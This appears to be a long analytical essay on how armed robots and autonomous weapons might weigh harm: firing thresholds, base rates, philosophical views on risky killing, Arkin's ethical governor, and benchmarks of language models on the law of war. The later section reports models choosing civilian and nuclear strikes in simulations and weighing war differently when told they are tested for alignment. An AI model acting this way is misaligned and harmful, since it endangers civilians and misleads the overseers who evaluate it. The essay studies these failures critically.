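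The formula can also represent the psychotic gunman. On McMahan's view he has the same moral status as a bystander, so his death has a weight of ten, however sure the robot is that he is dangerous. Firing then counts as 8.5 weighted deaths, so the robot could fire only if he were likely to kill more than twelve people.

The thresholds are very sensitive to n, which is a guess about the future that the robot cannot check. If the programmer sets n at 20 instead of 2, the first rule's threshold drops to 0.06 and the third rule's to 0.39. A programmer thinking of the worst school massacres could therefore build a robot that fires on weak evidence without having decided that it should.

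### Why a 99 per cent detector is nearly always wrong

It is easy to mistake a detector's accuracy for p, which also depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose that 10 out of every million people the robot encounters are attackers, and that its detector flags 99 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of everyone else. Per million people, it will flag about 10 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people, so only about 0.1 per cent of the people it flags are attackers.

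After an alarm, p is about 0.001, far below the lowest of the three thresholds. A designer who took it to be 0.99 would think the robot had passed all three. A robot that fired at every alarm would kill about 8,000 harmless people it aimed at and about 500 bystanders, and would prevent about 14 deaths.

The cause is the base rate, meaning how common real attackers are among all the people the machine observes. When attackers are this rare, even a small error rate among harmless people produces far more alarms than the attackers do. For a single alarm to bring p up to 0.90, a detector that still caught 99 per cent of attackers would have to flag only about one harmless person in a million. (A later section covers the error rates that researchers have measured.)

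The base rate depends on the situation. If teachers have reported shots inside the school, perhaps one in a hundred of the people the robot meets there is an attacker. Half of the same detector's alarms would then be correct. The second rule would permit firing at that accuracy, but the other two would not. The robot therefore needs an estimate of the base rate for its circumstances, and a bad estimate can get people killed, just as a bad camera can. A hoax call about a gunman would raise the estimate and make the robot more likely to shoot anyone in the building, including the officers responding to the call.

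Further evidence can make up for a low base rate. With this detector, each independent alarm multiplies the odds that the man is an attacker by 99. Three independent alarms would raise p from 10 in a million to about 0.91. But three pictures of a tripod from the same angle are not independent, because whatever misled the software in the first will probably mislead it in the other two. The robot would do better with a view from the other end of the corridor, or a microphone that picked up a shot.

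### Waiting, warning and less-lethal force

When p passes the firing threshold, firing is better than doing nothing, but it may still be unnecessary because the robot can nearly always wait a second and look again.

Suppose that one more second would certainly reveal what the man is holding. Let d be the extra deaths to expect from the delay if he is an attacker. Waiting costs p × d. In return, if he is harmless, the robot avoids both the risk of killing him and the risk to the people behind him. It should therefore wait if

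p × d < w × (1 − p) × (k + b)

At p = 0.95 and a weight of ten, the right-hand side is 0.425. Although p is already above the robot's threshold of 0.90, the robot should still wait unless d is more than about 0.45, meaning that an attacker would kill someone during the one-second wait nearly half the time. At p = 0.99, the limit on d falls to about 0.09. Waiting is less useful if the second look might leave the robot unsure, and it is useless if nothing the robot could see would change its decision.

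Bolinger (2020) argues in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* that a defender has a duty to look again before relying on threatening appearances, unless better evidence is unavailable or unreasonably burdensome to get, given the stakes. If she doesn't, the apparent attacker can complain that she risked his life to save herself a little trouble. The robot's d is also smaller than an officer's, because an officer's d would include the chance of her own death.

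A warning can end the threat, and the man's response is also evidence of whether he is an attacker. Suppose 95 per cent of harmless people would put the object down when told to, but only 30 per cent of attackers would. If the robot starts at p = 0.5 and the man does not obey, p rises to 0.93. If he obeys, it falls to 0.24. Some of the harmless people who do not obey will be deaf, too frightened to move, or leaning on the crutch that the robot has told them to drop. A robot whose programmer assumes that refusal shows hostility will be especially dangerous to them.

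Less-lethal force changes the calculation more than either. Suppose an electric shock would prevent only 30 per cent of the deaths, compared with 70 per cent for a bullet, but kills one target in a hundred and endangers no bystanders. Under the third rule, the robot may use the shock once p exceeds 0.14. The threshold for shooting rises from 0.90 to 0.97, because only the additional lives the bullet would save now count in its favour. If the shock prevented half of the deaths, the robot should never shoot, even if the target were certainly an attacker. The bullet would save on average 0.4 more lives than the shock, while its risk to bystanders, counted ten times, comes to 0.5.

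This assumes that the shock doesn't provoke an attacker who would otherwise have hesitated. The threshold is also so low that, at p = 0.14, about six out of every seven people the robot shocks are harmless. Because the formula includes deaths but not pain, falls or fear, a designer who relied on it alone would build a robot that routinely shocked innocent people.

Adding pain to the formula raises another difficulty. Many deontologists believe that no number of cured headaches could justify letting one person die. Lazar shows that this belief is hard to apply when the death is only possible, because the person might survive without help, and then the headaches would count toward the total. He thinks deontologists can keep the belief, but only with a more complicated theory. The same problem would arise in deciding how many painful shocks to harmless people are worth a small reduction in the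 risk of a killing.

### Whether expected harm is the right measure

Philosophers disagree about how uncertainty affects the right to kill. In a talk announced by the John Adams Institute, Jennifer Page tests five accounts of defensive killing under uncertainty against a hypothetical police shooting. She rejects two and judges the other three plausible.

One objection to this approach is that lives cannot be weighed against other things. Lazar replies that if we refused to compare them, we could almost never choose rationally. He supposes that killing an innocent person and destroying a national park are incomparable. A one-in-a-million chance of the killing would then also be incomparable with destroying the park, because anyone who could compare the small chance could work upwards to the certainty. Nearly every act carries some tiny risk of killing somebody, so the problem would arise for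 nearly every choice. This argument convincingly shows that the robot needs some weights, but it doesn't show that ten is a better weight than five or fifty.

Another approach is to apply the standard that juries use, allowing killing only when the defender is sure beyond a reasonable doubt that it is justified. Lazar (2017), in *In dubious battle*, favours a decision-theoretic approach over such a threshold. A reasonable-doubt threshold would stay the same whether the man was likely to kill two people or two hundred, whereas the thresholds derived above change with the stakes because they are calculated from them.

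Lazar also opposes rules that ignore risks below some cut-off, because the result depends on how the decision-maker divides up the possibilities. If the robot could ignore any risk below 1 per cent, and ten people stood behind the man, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of dying from the shot, it could consider each risk separately and ignore all ten. The calculation would then leave out 0.05 expected bystander deaths, although the danger would not have changed. Lazar thinks that each outcome should count in strict proportion to its probability and that moral concerns belong in the weights. A programmer has a practical reason to agree, because a court or a city council can see a weight of ten but could mistake a distorted probability for a fact about the world.

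Ranking options by expected harm also makes those with the same average number of deaths equally good, however the deaths are distributed. Lazar describes a villain who offers a choice between a coin and a die. If the coin lands heads, he kills Alf and Betty, and if it lands tails, he kills nobody. If the die comes up even, he kills Alf, and if odd, Betty. The expected number of deaths is one either way, so the formula ranks the options equally, but a cautious person would roll the die because at worst one person dies rather than two. Lazar thinks caution should increase when the worst case is really terrible. For the robot, that caution could favor either firing or holding fire, since people die in the worst case of each.

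In *Risky Killing* (2017), Lazar argues for a refinement that would change the thresholds: killing an innocent person is a graver wrong the more probable it was that the act would kill an innocent. In his example, a demolition worker named Allie blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. She wrongs him less if the probability that someone was inside was 0.01 than if she had heard a voice and the probability was 0.8. In the second case, she acts as though avoiding an innocent death were worth no more than 1.25 times the profit from the job. Lazar thinks this shows more disrespect for the man and leaves his safety more to luck.

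He illustrates the effect on a deliberate killing with artificial numbers. Killing an innocent person scores −100 if the killer was certain the person was innocent and −50 if she was certain the person was guilty, with a straight line in between. Killing a target who is 50 per cent likely to be liable then has an expected score of 0.5 × −75, or −37.5. Without the adjustment it would be −50, so an aim worth 40 would justify the killing only with the adjustment. If the weight on the death of the man in the corridor likewise falls from ten to five as p rises from 0 to 1, the third rule's threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.85. A robot that used the adjustment would therefore shoot slightly more people who were harmless, on the ground that each of those killings was less disrespectful, which the families might find hard to accept.

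Tadros (2018), in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, agrees that a wrongful intentional killing is less grave if the victim was more likely to have been liable, because the killer can cite that likelihood in her defence. But he denies that the chance of missing makes a successful killing less grave. A murderer who shoots from far away does not get a shorter sentence because he was likely to miss. He was trying to kill, so he cannot plead that he might have failed. Lazar disagrees. He thinks someone who spins the cylinder of a 1,000-chamber gun, fires and kills a man has wronged him more if 999 chambers were loaded than if one was.

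They disagree about k. In the formula, a less deadly rifle lowers the expected harm of firing at a harmless man, so if it stopped attackers equally well, the robot could fire on weaker evidence. If Tadros is right, it would be suspicious to justify an intentional killing that way. But he makes an exception for someone who has to try to kill but would be glad to fail, and a police robot's designers are in a similar position if they want to stop the man but don't want him to die. The practical difference is small in any case, because treating every shot as certain to kill would raise the third rule's threshold only from 0.90 to 0.92, a much smaller change than the choice of w makes.

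Even if the formula correctly identifies when firing is better, it doesn't determine whether the robot must fire. Under one of the decision rules that Lazar proposes, an agent may choose a worse option if the better one would require too great a sacrifice from the agent. A robot has nothing to sacrifice, so under this rule it would always have to take the option with the better expected result, and every permission to shoot would become a duty to shoot. Lazar also sketches a looser rule, under which the lives at stake can justify a killing without requiring it. The looser rule suits a robot better because it lets the designer set a margin above the threshold within which the robot still holds its fire. More broadly, he warns that unless philosophers work out a decision theory for deontologists, future AI agents "will all be consequentialists".

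### Whether the rule is fair to the person it kills

Bolinger denies that a high probability is enough. In one of her cases, an extraordinarily reliable source tells a dignitary that a man named Alishan is a skilled assassin who has come to kill her. When Alishan approaches to shake hands, she stuns him with a Taser, but the source was wrong. In another, Alex follows a woman through dark streets, stopping when she stops, and then rushes at her in an alley. She stuns him too, although he only meant to frighten her. Most people think that Alishan has been seriously wronged and that Alex has not, even though the evidence against Alishan may have been stronger.

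She argues that people owe each other a fair division of the risks of violence and of mistaken defence. A fair division lets defenders respond to certain public signals of aggression, such as aiming a weapon at someone. Everyone must know that the behaviour invites a defensive response and be able to avoid the behaviour without undue hardship. Alex sent such a signal, but Alishan could have done nothing to avoid his injury. A hooded sweatshirt cannot be a legitimate signal, because some people would have to give up part of their culture to avoid wearing one.

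Bolinger (2017), in *Reasonable mistakes and regulative norms*, cites the real case of Edmund Joubran, who was working in a corner shop when two men came in and one of them pointed a gun at him and demanded cash. Joubran shot one of the men dead, and police later found that the gun was a realistic toy. The robbers sent about as clear a signal as anyone could. The twelve-year-old in the school corridor is a harder case. Bolinger does not require the person to intend the signal, but she assumes that he is a responsible agent who can reasonably be expected to know what it means. A child absorbed in a game may not meet that condition, and the robot may not be able to tell from the far end of a corridor that he is a child.

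On this account a robot should not fire just because p is above 0.90. The number might come from an anonymous tip, the time of day and the neighbourhood, rather than from anything the man did. The shootings in Gibraltar, where soldiers acted on confident intelligence about a bomb that did not exist, show that this can happen to human shooters too. Bolinger argues for relying on signals partly because frightened people cannot calculate probabilities and need simple cues. That reason does not apply to a computer, which can do the calculation easily. Her other reason is that people can only avoid looking dangerous if they know what looks dangerous. This applies even more strongly to a robot, because hardly anyone knows what its software responds to. A designer should therefore require both a high p and threatening conduct by the person himself. People will sometimes die because of the second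 requirement, since an attacker with a hidden bomb may give no signal.

Defenders of the robot could answer that its rule is fair over thousands of encounters. If robots fired a thousand times with p at exactly 0.9, they would prevent about 1,260 deaths and kill about 130 innocent people (80 harmless targets and 50 bystanders). Every pupil might be safer with the robots than without them, including those whom the robots would later shoot by mistake. The pupils might all have agreed to the rule if asked beforehand.

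Lazar rejects arguments of this kind because they justify a decision now by its good long-run results, which he thinks is exactly what deontologists oppose. He accepts that people may expose each other to small risks as part of a fair social arrangement, with driving as his main example, but he does not think such an arrangement gives anyone the right to run a large risk of killing someone. If the robot fires at a harmless man with p at 0.9, he has an 80 per cent chance of dying. The designer can reply that before the robots arrived the man's risk was tiny, like a pedestrian's. That reply works only if the risk falls evenly. Someone who walks through the school on a crutch every day faces far more risk than the other pupils and gets no more protection.

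Tadros is less troubled by uneven risk. He sees no strong reason to prefer killing a random member of a group to killing a particular person if the expected number of deaths is the same. That view is plausible for a single shot but much less so for a policy, because the same people can bear the extra risk every day for years, and they could have pointed this out before the robots were switched on.

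The risks also add up over repeated shots. When p is 0.9, each shot has an 8 per cent chance of killing a harmless target. After nine such shots, the robot is more likely than not to have killed at least one, even though each shot passed the test when the robot took it. *Anton's Game* (Lazar 2016) examines the shortcomings of a simple expected-value approach to repeated risky decisions. *Ethics and Expectations*, also by Lazar, describes a trolley that may loop back to the junction after killing whoever is on the loop. Someone who pulled the lever to save lives, but killed a person and saved no one, then has to decide whether that death is a reason to go on or to stop. Lazar thinks moral philosophy still needs a theory of such sequences. A robot's designers cannot wait for one, because the firing threshold they set applies to every encounter the robot will have. At the least, they can limit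 how many people it may kill by mistake before someone has to switch it off.

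## Programs that have tried to weigh harm

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues built a program that decides whether a robot may kill. They called it an ethical governor, after the governor that James Watt added to the steam engine to keep it within safe limits. The program checks each lethal action a robot proposes and can block it. The US Army Research Office paid for the work, and the prototype ran only on a simulated drone. The software is old, but the published design describes each step, so readers can see which ones involve moral judgements.

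The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. The rest of the robot may propose anything. In the tests the drone's main program proposed an attack on every enemy it recognised, so all of the restraint had to come from the governor. (Arkin hoped that such machines might behave better than soldiers, a claim for a later section.)

### The order of the checks

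The drone's perception system gives each object a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a number for how certain it is. Someone sets a certainty threshold for each class before the mission. Below that threshold, the drone is not allowed to attack, but it can manoeuvre for a better look. The threshold is similar to the firing threshold in the corridor, but it applies to what the target is rather than what it is about to do. It also doesn't change with the number of lives at stake.

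The governor next checks the prohibitions. It keeps prohibitions from the laws of war in a permanent store, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and those from the mission's rules of engagement in a temporary store. Each prohibition is a logical condition. For example, an attack is forbidden if the drone has identified a target that is close to a cultural landmark. A single prohibition is enough to stop an attack, however valuable the target.

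If no prohibition applies, the governor checks for an obligation, such as a rule that the drone must engage enemy convoys. If there is none, the drone holds fire. The governor therefore permits only the attacks that commanders have required. This is cautious if they require few, but an order to engage all convoys removes most of the caution.

When the governor blocks an attack, the drone returns to its mission, and the governor reports which rule was responsible so that the planning software or a human can try something else. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the drone sends friendly forces a request to take him prisoner.

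### The search for the least carnage

An attack that passes these checks goes to a proportionality routine, which chooses the weapon and the point of release. The routine starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position from which it would do so. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, then keeps the one with the least estimated "carnage", meaning damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops.

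If even that position causes too much carnage for the target's importance, or if every position breaks a prohibition, the routine switches to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon has an acceptable position, the drone does not fire.

The prototype uses a table to limit collateral damage. Someone rates the target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and the table gives the most collateral damage the governor allows for that rating.

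| Military necessity of the target | Worst collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin describes these values as purely hypothetical, and the weapon data were hypothetical too. In the prototype's data, a chain gun had a 2 per cent chance of success against a convoy of two to four vehicles, a Hellfire missile 20 per cent and a GBU-12 bomb 90 per cent. In the same data, the gun could hurt civilians within 1 foot of the point of impact, the missile within 20 feet and the bomb within 2,000 feet.

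### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's team described two test scenarios in detail. In both, the drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs and could attack only inside two kill zones. The targets had a military necessity rating of 2, so the governor could permit no more than low collateral damage.

In the first, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside a kill zone, the drone had identified them with confidence, and its main program ordered an attack. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, determined that the prohibition applied, and suppressed the attack without assessing proportionality.

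In the second, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The convoy was in a kill zone, and the drone had identified it with enough certainty. No prohibition ruled out the attack itself, and the rules of engagement required it. The routine then tried the GBU-12. It rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital, because the laws of war forbid that, and positions that would have damaged the apartment building, because the target was not important enough. It found a position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and the governor allowed the drone to bomb.

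Both scenarios came out as the designers intended, so the code applied its rules correctly, but it is much less clear that the rules were right in the second case. The routine stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result, so it never compared the bomb with the missiles. If each of the four Hellfires had an independent 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, firing all of them would succeed about 59 per cent of the time, and the taxi would probably be safe. A commander might still prefer the bomb's 90 per cent chance. But Additional Protocol I requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons, and to meet that duty, or Lazar's test of necessity, the governor would have to compare the weapons.

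The routine also leaves out any remaining doubt about the target, since its only inputs are the target, the military necessity and the setting. Suppose the certainty threshold is 0.9 and the drone identifies an enemy convoy with exactly 90 per cent certainty. One in ten such convoys will be civilian, but the estimate of civilian deaths won't include their drivers. The formula in the last section handles this better because it counts the chance that the target is harmless as a reason not to fire.

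### What people supplied by hand

Arkin's team assumed that the drone could tell enemies from civilians and knew how likely it was to be wrong. They called this a major assumption and expected the technology to make it true eventually. It is still not safe to assume. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) gave three small commercial AI models pictures of civilian and hostile drones in a simulated defence task, and each model mistook at least one civilian drone for an enemy. Better models help. In a similar simulation in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a low-cost model called a civilian camera drone an approaching threat, while a near-frontier one recognised it. These are single examples and give no error rates. (The next section covers perception properly.)

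People also had to enter the importance of the target. The governor does not calculate whether destroying a convoy would matter to the war. If someone enters a 2 and the front collapses an hour later, that rating may be badly out of date.

The weighing took place in the table, which set the acceptable level of harm. Its entries for levels 3 and 4 are identical. Level 5 permits high collateral damage with no upper limit, so a target rated 5 could justify any number of civilian deaths that did not break a specific prohibition. A different author could have filled in the table differently, and the governor would have enforced that version just as reliably.

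Bellaby (2021) argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that people must still choose which ethical theory to program. Absolute prohibitions, weighing harms against benefits, and the traditional criteria of a just war restrict violence in quite different ways, and agreement on basic principles is not enough to write a program. Arkin himself chose to combine two of these, applying absolute prohibitions first and counting casualties afterwards. This order is reasonable because it stops the count from overriding the protection of hospitals.

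### Casualty cut-offs for human commanders

Before a strike, American military planners estimate how many civilians it is likely to kill. If this estimate, called the non-combatant casualty value, exceeds a cut-off, the Secretary of Defense or the President must approve the strike (Drinkall, 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*).

The rules are often classified. Drinkall gives two published cut-offs, both taken from Gregory McNeal, who pieced them together in 2014 from leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike estimated to kill 30 civilians needed higher approval. In Afghanistan in 2008, the figure for strikes in towns was reportedly 35. Drinkall warns against reading the difference as a change in moral principle, because cut-offs vary with the theatre, the period and the mission.

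The Iraqi cut-off determines who decides on a strike, whereas Arkin's table determines what the drone may do. A strike expected to kill 25 civilians to destroy one supply truck would fall below the cut-off, but it could still be excessive and therefore illegal. A strike expected to kill 40 might go ahead if the President approved it. The cut-off also doesn't account for military advantage, which a person still has to judge. A designer who turned the figure of 30 into a firing rule would be misusing it.

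Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) proposes decision-aid software whose advice would respect humanitarian law and the rules of engagement, with a human as the final and sole decision-maker. Hensoldt makes military sensors, so it has an obvious interest in presenting such systems as ethical.

### Weights from a simulation

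*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes that software calculate the weights for ethical measures, instead of people setting them by hand. The method is meant for testing autonomous weapons in more simulated situations than a commander could judge one by one. People would approve the ethical measures beforehand and choose between a few final options afterwards. The paper adds that an autonomous weapon could use the same method to decide whether to fire at a target.

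One method sets how much each harm score should count, assuming that someone has already found a satisfactory way to score harm. It draws on information theory, the mathematics of how much a piece of data tells an observer. A measure that hardly varies does not help anyone choose, so it should get little weight. For example, if casualties remain high in every military scenario, they should count for less.

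This method makes sense if the only choice is between attacks. If all of them would kill a hundred civilians, the civilian toll gives no reason to prefer one. But the method is a bad way to decide whether to attack at all, because it gives civilian casualties the least weight when no attack can avoid them. It is acceptable only if the software always includes holding fire among the options it compares.

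In their invented test case, an enemy armoured formation approaches a friendly patrol, with no known civilians nearby. The weapon scores each situation on two attributes, force protection and proportionality. Force protection represents the military advantage of attacking, and proportionality represents how far ethical considerations permit an attack. Protecting the patrol is more prominent in scenario 1, while the situations in scenario 2 are ethically more complex. The authors drew 300 samples for each combination of scenario and attribute, 1,200 in all. Force protection averaged 15 in scenario 1 and 8 in scenario 2. Proportionality averaged 4 in scenario 1 and 10 in scenario 2.

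The weights come from the variances, which measure how widely the scores spread around those averages. For force protection the variances were 7.0 in scenario 1 and 2.5 in scenario 2, so scenario 1 accounts for 0.74 of the total and scenario 2 for 0.26. For proportionality they were 1.0 and 4.0, giving shares of 0.20 and 0.80. The first method then calculates the entropy of each pair of shares:

entropy = −(share 1 × log share 1 + share 2 × log share 2)

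Each attribute's weight is its entropy divided by the sum of both entropies. In the second method, an expert also guesses the shares in advance, and an attribute gets more weight the further the simulation departs from the guess. The third compares each attribute's entropy with that of the others. The software multiplies the average scores by the weights and adds them up. The weapon is more suitable for use in the scenario with the higher total.

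| Method | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Scenario 1 total | Scenario 2 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Departure from the expert's guess | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison with other attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The expert's guess reverses the ranking, which Akay and colleagues take as evidence that human judgement should be part of the process. Judging by the arithmetic, all three methods seem to have a more basic problem.

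The first method gives more weight to the attribute whose variance is spread more evenly between the scenarios, because entropy is highest when the two shares are equal. This contradicts the paper's own principle that an attribute with similar variance everywhere should not get a high weight. Using one minus the entropy (with base-2 logarithms) would follow the principle. It gives weights of about 0.38 and 0.62 and puts scenario 2 first.

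The second method gives an attribute more weight the further the simulation's results are from the expert's guess. The expert guessed shares of 0.1 and 0.9 for proportionality, and the simulation produced 0.2 and 0.8. If the expert had guessed correctly, proportionality would have had a weight of zero, so an expert who understood the ethical side of the problem perfectly would remove it from the decision. The third method always gives equal weights when there are only two attributes.

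The result also depends on the units. Doubling every proportionality score would leave the entropy weights unchanged but make scenario 2 win by about 13.6 to 11.8. The paper acknowledges that each measure's range has to reflect its moral importance and that the decision-maker must approve it, but choosing that range amounts to choosing the measure's weight.

### Language models that know the rules

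A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can answer questions about harm in seconds without a table of weights. It has learned a great deal of law and military history from its training text, and researchers have recently run several tests of how it uses that knowledge.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Even the stronger models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Newer models would probably score higher, but the test does not measure how well a model weighs harms. In one question, destroying a target would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" military advantage. The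 correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions, so a model can choose it without judging whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

Models are also good at refusing plainly illegal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests for help in violating humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests, but real proportionality decisions seldom involve an explicit request to commit a crime.

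In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on scenarios closer to real decisions. They turned 136 episodes from conflicts since 1945 into anonymous tactical scenarios, involving problems such as human shields and military objectives beside protected buildings, and asked nine models for a plan. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0 per cent of the points where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 per cent and Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, at 31.0 per cent. The most common violations were disproportionate force (38 per cent of the total) and attacks on protected sites (27 per cent). The larger models' violations mostly came from misjudging difficult trade-offs, while the small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

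The small models matter because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only its onboard computer. Li and colleagues ran them on a gaming laptop, where an answer took about 30 seconds, while the tactical limit was five. Compressing the models made them a little faster, but at the strongest compression Llama's compliance fell to 7.5 per cent.

The exact scores deserve some caution. Three of the nine language models tested also did the grading, using checklists written by experts in military law. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.6, which came first. Checklists limit how far a grader can favour itself, but human graders would have been more convincing.

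Drinkall let models choose targets over a longer crisis. In each of 90 simulations, one model played six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy and strikes on military targets, on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Llama-3.1 chose at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth.

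Drinkall also gave each non-military target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three historical attacks of the same kind, such as 5 for a bridge and 221 for a residential area. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The absolute figures mean little, because each rests on three historical cases and because the menu offered refugee camps as targets. The increase is more informative, since the menu and its values did not change. A model that passes a test of single questions may become more willing to harm civilians as a conflict goes on. These models are now old, and current ones might not choose the same targets.

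### Weights that move with the wording

Researchers can estimate how much weight a language model gives each fact by changing one fact at a time and seeing how the answer changes. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) did this with 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin set five facts to either low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times.

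The average rating was 20.7. Raising the probability of success from low to high increased a model's rating by 1.14 standard deviations, a measure of how much its answers usually varied. Increasing the number of civilian victims lowered the rating by 0.81 standard deviations. The probability of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models, and the number of civilian victims was the most important for the other three.

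Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. The average fell to 7.3, and civilian victims became the most important fact for 12 models. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. Any change in the weight of civilian victims was too small to distinguish from chance.

The language of a prompt can affect whether a model uses force. In the simulated crises of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 93 per cent of runs of one scenario when the prompt was in English and in 17 per cent when it was in Japanese. Five other models launched in nearly every condition, regardless of language.

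Both experiments concern government decisions, and a model might be more consistent when judging a single shot. Even so, the experiments are a strong reason not to let a language model set the weights for a weapon. The corridor formula's weight of ten stays the same until someone changes it, whereas a language model can weigh harms differently because of a sentence that has nothing to do with the facts. It may also weigh them differently in an announced test than in the field.

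Less evidence is available for police robots. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (2026) tested three models on 75 questions based on Korean police manuals, but the questions covered police duties in general rather than the use of force in particular.

### Lives and military advantage have no common unit

A critic could object that no program of this kind can work in war, because military advantage and civilian lives have no common unit. The corridor formula can subtract deaths from deaths, but nobody knows how many people in a taxi it would be acceptable to kill in order to destroy a convoy. On this view, any number that puts the two on one scale is made up, and using a computer only makes it look exact.

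The usual reply is that commanders already compare military advantage with civilian harm, since they couldn't obey the ban on excessive civilian harm otherwise. A comparison also doesn't always need a common unit. Almost anyone would agree that destroying an apartment building full of people to kill one sentry is excessive, without first deciding how many residents' lives a sentry is worth. Arkin's table similarly matches ranks of importance with ranks of damage.

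The reply shows that comparison is possible, but it helps a programmer less than it seems to, because people who agree about extreme cases can still disagree about the cases in between. Two careful commanders may disagree about whether hitting the convoy justified the harm to the people in the taxi, and perhaps neither is mistaken. Each judges a particular strike, knowing what the convoy was carrying and what the enemy was doing that day, and can be asked to defend the decision. A table fixes one answer for every such case before the drone takes off. Even the American cut-offs set a number only for civilian harm and leave a person to judge the military advantage.

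Some comparisons need no common unit. If two release positions would destroy the same convoy equally well, the drone should choose the one that endangers fewer civilians, and software can make that comparison without assigning a value to the convoy. This was the most useful part of Arkin's routine. The difficulty begins when reducing civilian deaths would also reduce the chance of success, as with the missiles and the bomb. The program could then refer the decision to a human, as the American system does above its cut-off. A weapon with no link to an operator, like the drones at Zaporizhzhia, could not do this and would have to hold its fire.

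## What the machine would have to perceive

Arkin assumed that the drone using his governor could identify its targets and had a reliable estimate of its own error rate. The corridor formula likewise needed the threat probability as an input. No sensor measures such a probability. A camera records light, a microphone records changes in air pressure, and a laser scanner records the distance to the surface its beam hits. Software has to infer from those readings whether a man is about to murder somebody, and many of the steps are guesses about people.

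| What the rule needs to know | What sensors can measure | What the software must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a weapon? | Shape, size, metal | That the object is a working gun |
| Can he use it? | Grip, distance, line of sight | That it is loaded and he knows how to fire it |
| Does he intend harm? | Posture, movement, speech | What he means to do |
| Is the harm imminent? | Direction and speed of the barrel | When he will fire, if he does |
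| Has he surrendered? | Position of the hands, dropped objects | That he has given up and means it |
| Who is behind him? | Distance to visible people and walls | Who is out of sight, and where people will move |

### Gun detectors in schools

Many American schools have bought software that looks for weapons. It only alerts staff or the police, so these schools have in effect been testing one component of an armed robot. The most common kind uses video from a school's existing security cameras. It labels the objects in each frame, for example as a dog, a person or a possible gun, and sends suspicious images to people who check them, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026).

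On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, eating Doritos with friends after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. At 7.04 p.m. the school's detection system, Omnilert, reported a possible gun. By 7.06 safety officials had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. The principal did not notice the cancellation and reported the alert to a school police officer at 7.17. That officer called the local precinct, and police arrived at 7.23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

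Allen and three friends have since sued. According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), their complaint alleges that eight officers ran at them, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed all four. One officer allegedly thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

The people who checked the picture judged it correctly within two minutes, and the harm occurred because their answer was not passed on. A robot acting without human approval would have had only the 7.04 alert.

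Accounts of what misled the software differ. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The state's inspector general for education concluded that the bag was not the cause and that the system had reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, as The Baltimore Banner reported. Better lighting would fix one of these faults and not the other. (The inspector general also found no racial bias, which Allen's grandfather disputes. Whether a machine may use race or age at all is a matter for the next section.)

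The inspector general's figures also show how an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. The system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023 from about 9,500 cameras. If "thousands" means fewer than ten thousand, the average camera raised only about one alert in two years. Fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts required a call to the police, and some of those calls may not have involved a gun, so the chance that an alert was genuine was below 0.01. The lowest of the three firing thresholds in the corridor was 0.39. These figures do not give a tested error rate, because nobody knows how many guns the cameras missed.

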